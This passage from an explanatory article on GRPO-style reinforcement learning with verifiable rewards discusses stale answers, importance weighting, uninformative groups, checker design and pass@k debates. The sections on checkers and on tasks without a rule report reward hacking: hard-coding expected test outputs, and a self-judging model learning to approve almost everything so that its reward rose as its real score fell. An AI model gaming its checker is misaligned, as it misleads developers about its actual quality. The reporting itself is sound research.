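| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% (20.5 h) | 25.5% (13.3 h) | 29.7% (12.4 h) |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% (58.2 h) | 41.2% (23.6 h) | 48.2% (25.9 h) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% (61.9 h) | 60.2% (54.5 h) | 68.6% (51.3 h) |

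Using old answers without any other change lowered GRPO's scores by 4 to 9 points. µ-GRPO recovered that loss on four of the five models, though on three of them its lead over standard GRPO was less than a point. On Qwen3-Base-8B, it scored two points lower than standard GRPO but took less than half the time. In a test on programming problems, it reached 38.6% in 46 hours, compared with 39.3% in 99 hours for standard GRPO.

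The researchers evaluated each model on the test problems every 200 updates and reported the snapshot with the best average on those same problems. All the figures are therefore probably a little high, and the table would still show the peak score of a run that collapsed late.

They also varied the number of batches for Qwen2.5-Math-7B while holding the number of updates at 4,096. One batch gave 45.7%, two gave 46.1%, four gave 48.0% and eight gave 47.3%. The single-batch run is offline training on the starting model's answers, and it came within about two points of the best result. A few refreshes seem to give most of the benefit of new answers here.

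Old answers also stay useful for a long time. In another test, the researchers trained only on one fixed set of answers and varied the number of problems per update. Accuracy reached 44.2% with 32 problems per update (1,259 updates in total) and 41.9% with 256 (157 updates). The benefit of the extra updates outweighed the harm from using stale answers.

### What makes old answers dangerous

With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fall outside the range as the model moves away from the copy that wrote the answers. Learning slows and then levels off. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to between 0 and 5, accuracy rose quickly but later collapsed.

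The researchers traced the collapse to wrong answers. The model trains on wrong answers from the same source for hundreds of updates, so some tokens in them become extremely unlikely. They marked every wrong-answer token whose ratio had fallen below 0.0001. Removing only the marked tokens from training didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did.

The reason is that GRPO weights each token by its own ratio and ignores how likely the model is to reach that point in the answer. The correct weight for the whole text up to token $t$ is a product:

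$$\rho_1 \times \rho_2 \times \cdots \times \rho_t$$

Suppose one token has a ratio of 0.0001, the next has a ratio of 0.9, and all earlier ratios are 1. The correct weight for the second token is 0.00009, but GRPO gives it 0.9, which is 10,000 times too large. Training then keeps lowering the probability of text that follows an opening the model would almost never write. Because all tokens depend on the same parameters, this can damage answers the model does write. µ-GRPO keeps the wide clipping range but leaves out any wrong answer that contains a marked token.

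Using the full product everywhere would bring back the enormous variance of importance weights over long episodes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, bound the error of using single-token weights instead:

$$\text{error} \le |A|\left(e^{D}-1\right)\sum_t \|s_t\|, \qquad D = \sum_t |\log \rho_t|$$

where $s_t$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability. If each token in a 1,000-token answer has changed in probability by 0.1%, the factor $e^D - 1$ is about 1.7. If each has changed by 1%, it is over 20,000. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, but this helps explain why training can seem stable for a long time and then fail suddenly.

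Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, also found that wrong answers dominate the updates. Models write longer answers to hard problems, so wrong answers contribute more tokens, and early in training wrong answers are also more common. As staleness increased in their runs, training became less stable and the model's choice of tokens became less varied. To correct the imbalance, they adjust the clipping limits at each update so that right answers contribute at least a set share of the update.

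### Disagreement about safe limits

Other studies from 2026 found problems at much lower levels of staleness. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With new answers every 96 updates and no importance weights, accuracy peaked at 73% to 74% and then fell below 30% in all three runs. With each token's importance weight capped at 2, accuracy ended between 76% and 79%. When the answers were at most 63 updates old, even the runs without importance weights ended between 74% and 78%.

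*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* reports a similar limit for GRPO, whose accuracy was steady up to 64 updates per refresh but lower at 128. The accuracy of the paper's own method, GGPO, stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% from 8 to 128 updates per refresh.

*Sampler Replay* (2026) describes tests on two models with fewer than a billion parameters, which wrote new answers every 64 updates. Training failed unless the method gave less weight to tokens whose probabilities had changed a lot. The paper adds that this weighting also makes the updates smaller, which could be the real reason it helps.

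The number of updates that is safe depends on the model, the learning rate and how the method handles old tokens. Software bugs can also decide the result. In Pan's uncorrected runs, the program was supposed to clip the ratios, but it divided the model's probabilities by the same model's recomputed probabilities instead of the recorded ones. Every ratio was therefore 1, and clipping never happened. In another set-up, a queue reused its first batch for 33 updates, and the capped-weight method fell to zero reward. The same method learned steadily when every update used a new batch. In both cases the logs showed the intended staleness, so the bug could not be seen in them.

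Correct propensities matter here for the same reason as at the help desk. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, record each token's probability when the model writes it. They combine single-token weights with a penalty for how far the probabilities of the current and later tokens have moved from those of a recent copy of the model. They prove that, if the old answers have adequate coverage, the average update is zero only at the method's target policy. In practice they shorten and cap the penalty, which the proof doesn't cover. Their method beat GRPO in all seven comparisons with old answers, by up to 2.6 points, and did about as well as GRPO with fresh ones.

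### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all eight are right. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the chance that a group of $N$ answers contains both kinds:

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

The chance that a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones is 99% when $p$ is one half, 8% when $p$ is 1%, and 0.8% when $p$ is 0.1%. Fresh checks therefore help least on the hardest problems. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch because the answers were all right or all wrong.

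A group can also contain both kinds of answer and still miss a rare correct method. If the model uses that method successfully in a share $\tau$ of its answers, the chance of this is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose $p$ is 50% and $\tau$ is 5%. The chance is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare method. Groups of eight, a common size, often produce an update that makes the common correct methods more likely and can make the rare one less likely. Plyusov and colleagues reduce this effect by giving less weight to problems the model already solves often.

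As another remedy, *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a copy of the model the correct answer and asks it to reason towards that answer. The method keeps the attempts that succeed and trains the model to make similar predictions without the hint. On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B rose from 41.5% to 82.9% after ten hours, compared with 73.9% for GRPO. On biology questions the two methods were almost level, at 69.0% and 68.1%. The method needs the answer itself, so it wouldn't work with a checker that can only recognise a correct answer.

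### Checkers that measure the wrong thing

If a test suite has three cases, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass. The score is fresh and exact, but rerunning the same tests will never reveal that the program fails on a fourth case. Training can exploit such a rule much as it exploits an error in a reward model.

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) returns to the problem of right answers reached through faulty steps. The researchers kept the first 90% of a model's reasoning and had the model write new endings. For short, correct answers to hard problems, the new endings were right only 74% of the time on average. Some of the original answers were probably lucky, and GRPO would have rewarded all their steps as if they were sound. The new endings matched the original results more closely for longer answers.

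### Tasks without a rule

Most chatbot requests have no answer key. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) breaks each request into a checklist and has a language model judge whether an answer meets each item. The reward is the share of items met. At the help desk, the items might be that a reply names the right product, includes a working link and avoids jargon. If the judge's errors on $K$ items are independent, the variance of their average is at most $1/(4K)$, so a longer list gives a steadier score. But a reply that meets two of the three conditions gets two-thirds of the reward even if missing the third makes it useless.

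This method raised the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by up to 11.1 points. A rule scored the test but was not used in training. When the model being trained also acted as the judge, with no safeguard on its judgements, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The reward it gave itself rose as it learned to approve almost everything. Dash and colleagues prevent this by also training the judge on labelled examples and penalising it for approving too readily.

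A fixed judge can also become less reliable. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a fixed judge of generated images agreed less and less with outside raters as the image model changed. Retraining the judge on its own labels restored agreement only briefly, and peak agreement fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. The new labels contained no outside information, so they couldn't correct the judge's errors.

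Developers often train on both kinds of task, and Lanchantin and colleagues show that the order matters. In their study, a GPT-4o judge scored both instruction tests.

| Training with online DPO | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics, scored by a rule | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Instructions, scored by a reward model | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
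| Mathematics, then instructions | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Instructions, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on instructions alone made the model much worse at mathematics, even when it had just learned mathematics. The reward model's scores did not reflect this drop. Mixing in problems whose answers a rule can score preserved nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

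### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 40% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

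Several studies found this pattern. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), models trained with GRPO did better than the starting model with few attempts, but the starting model caught up with or overtook them by 256 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the starting model solves only occasionally, where training can remove the few answers that worked. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives, not how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

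*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling average can hide real gains. It finds that training makes it possible to solve some problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on difficult tests, while training on easier problems could lower it.

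Some of the problems that the starting model failed 256 times would seem newly solvable by luck alone. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training. Testing the starting model a second time on the same problems would show how many problems this affects. The gain from training on the hardest problems is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on selecting problems that the starting model happened to fail.

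Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in a strict sense training can only make existing answers more likely. But suppose a problem needs two techniques, and the starting model uses each in 1% of its answers, independently of the other. Only one answer in 10,000 uses both, so 256 attempts would probably include none, and a log written by the starting model would need about 10,000 answers to contain one example. If training on easier problems raises the use of each technique to 30%, then 9% of answers use both, and a group of eight has a better than even chance of containing one. The checker can then reward the combination directly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) pursues a related idea, using repeated attempts to measure how hard each problem is for a particular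 model.
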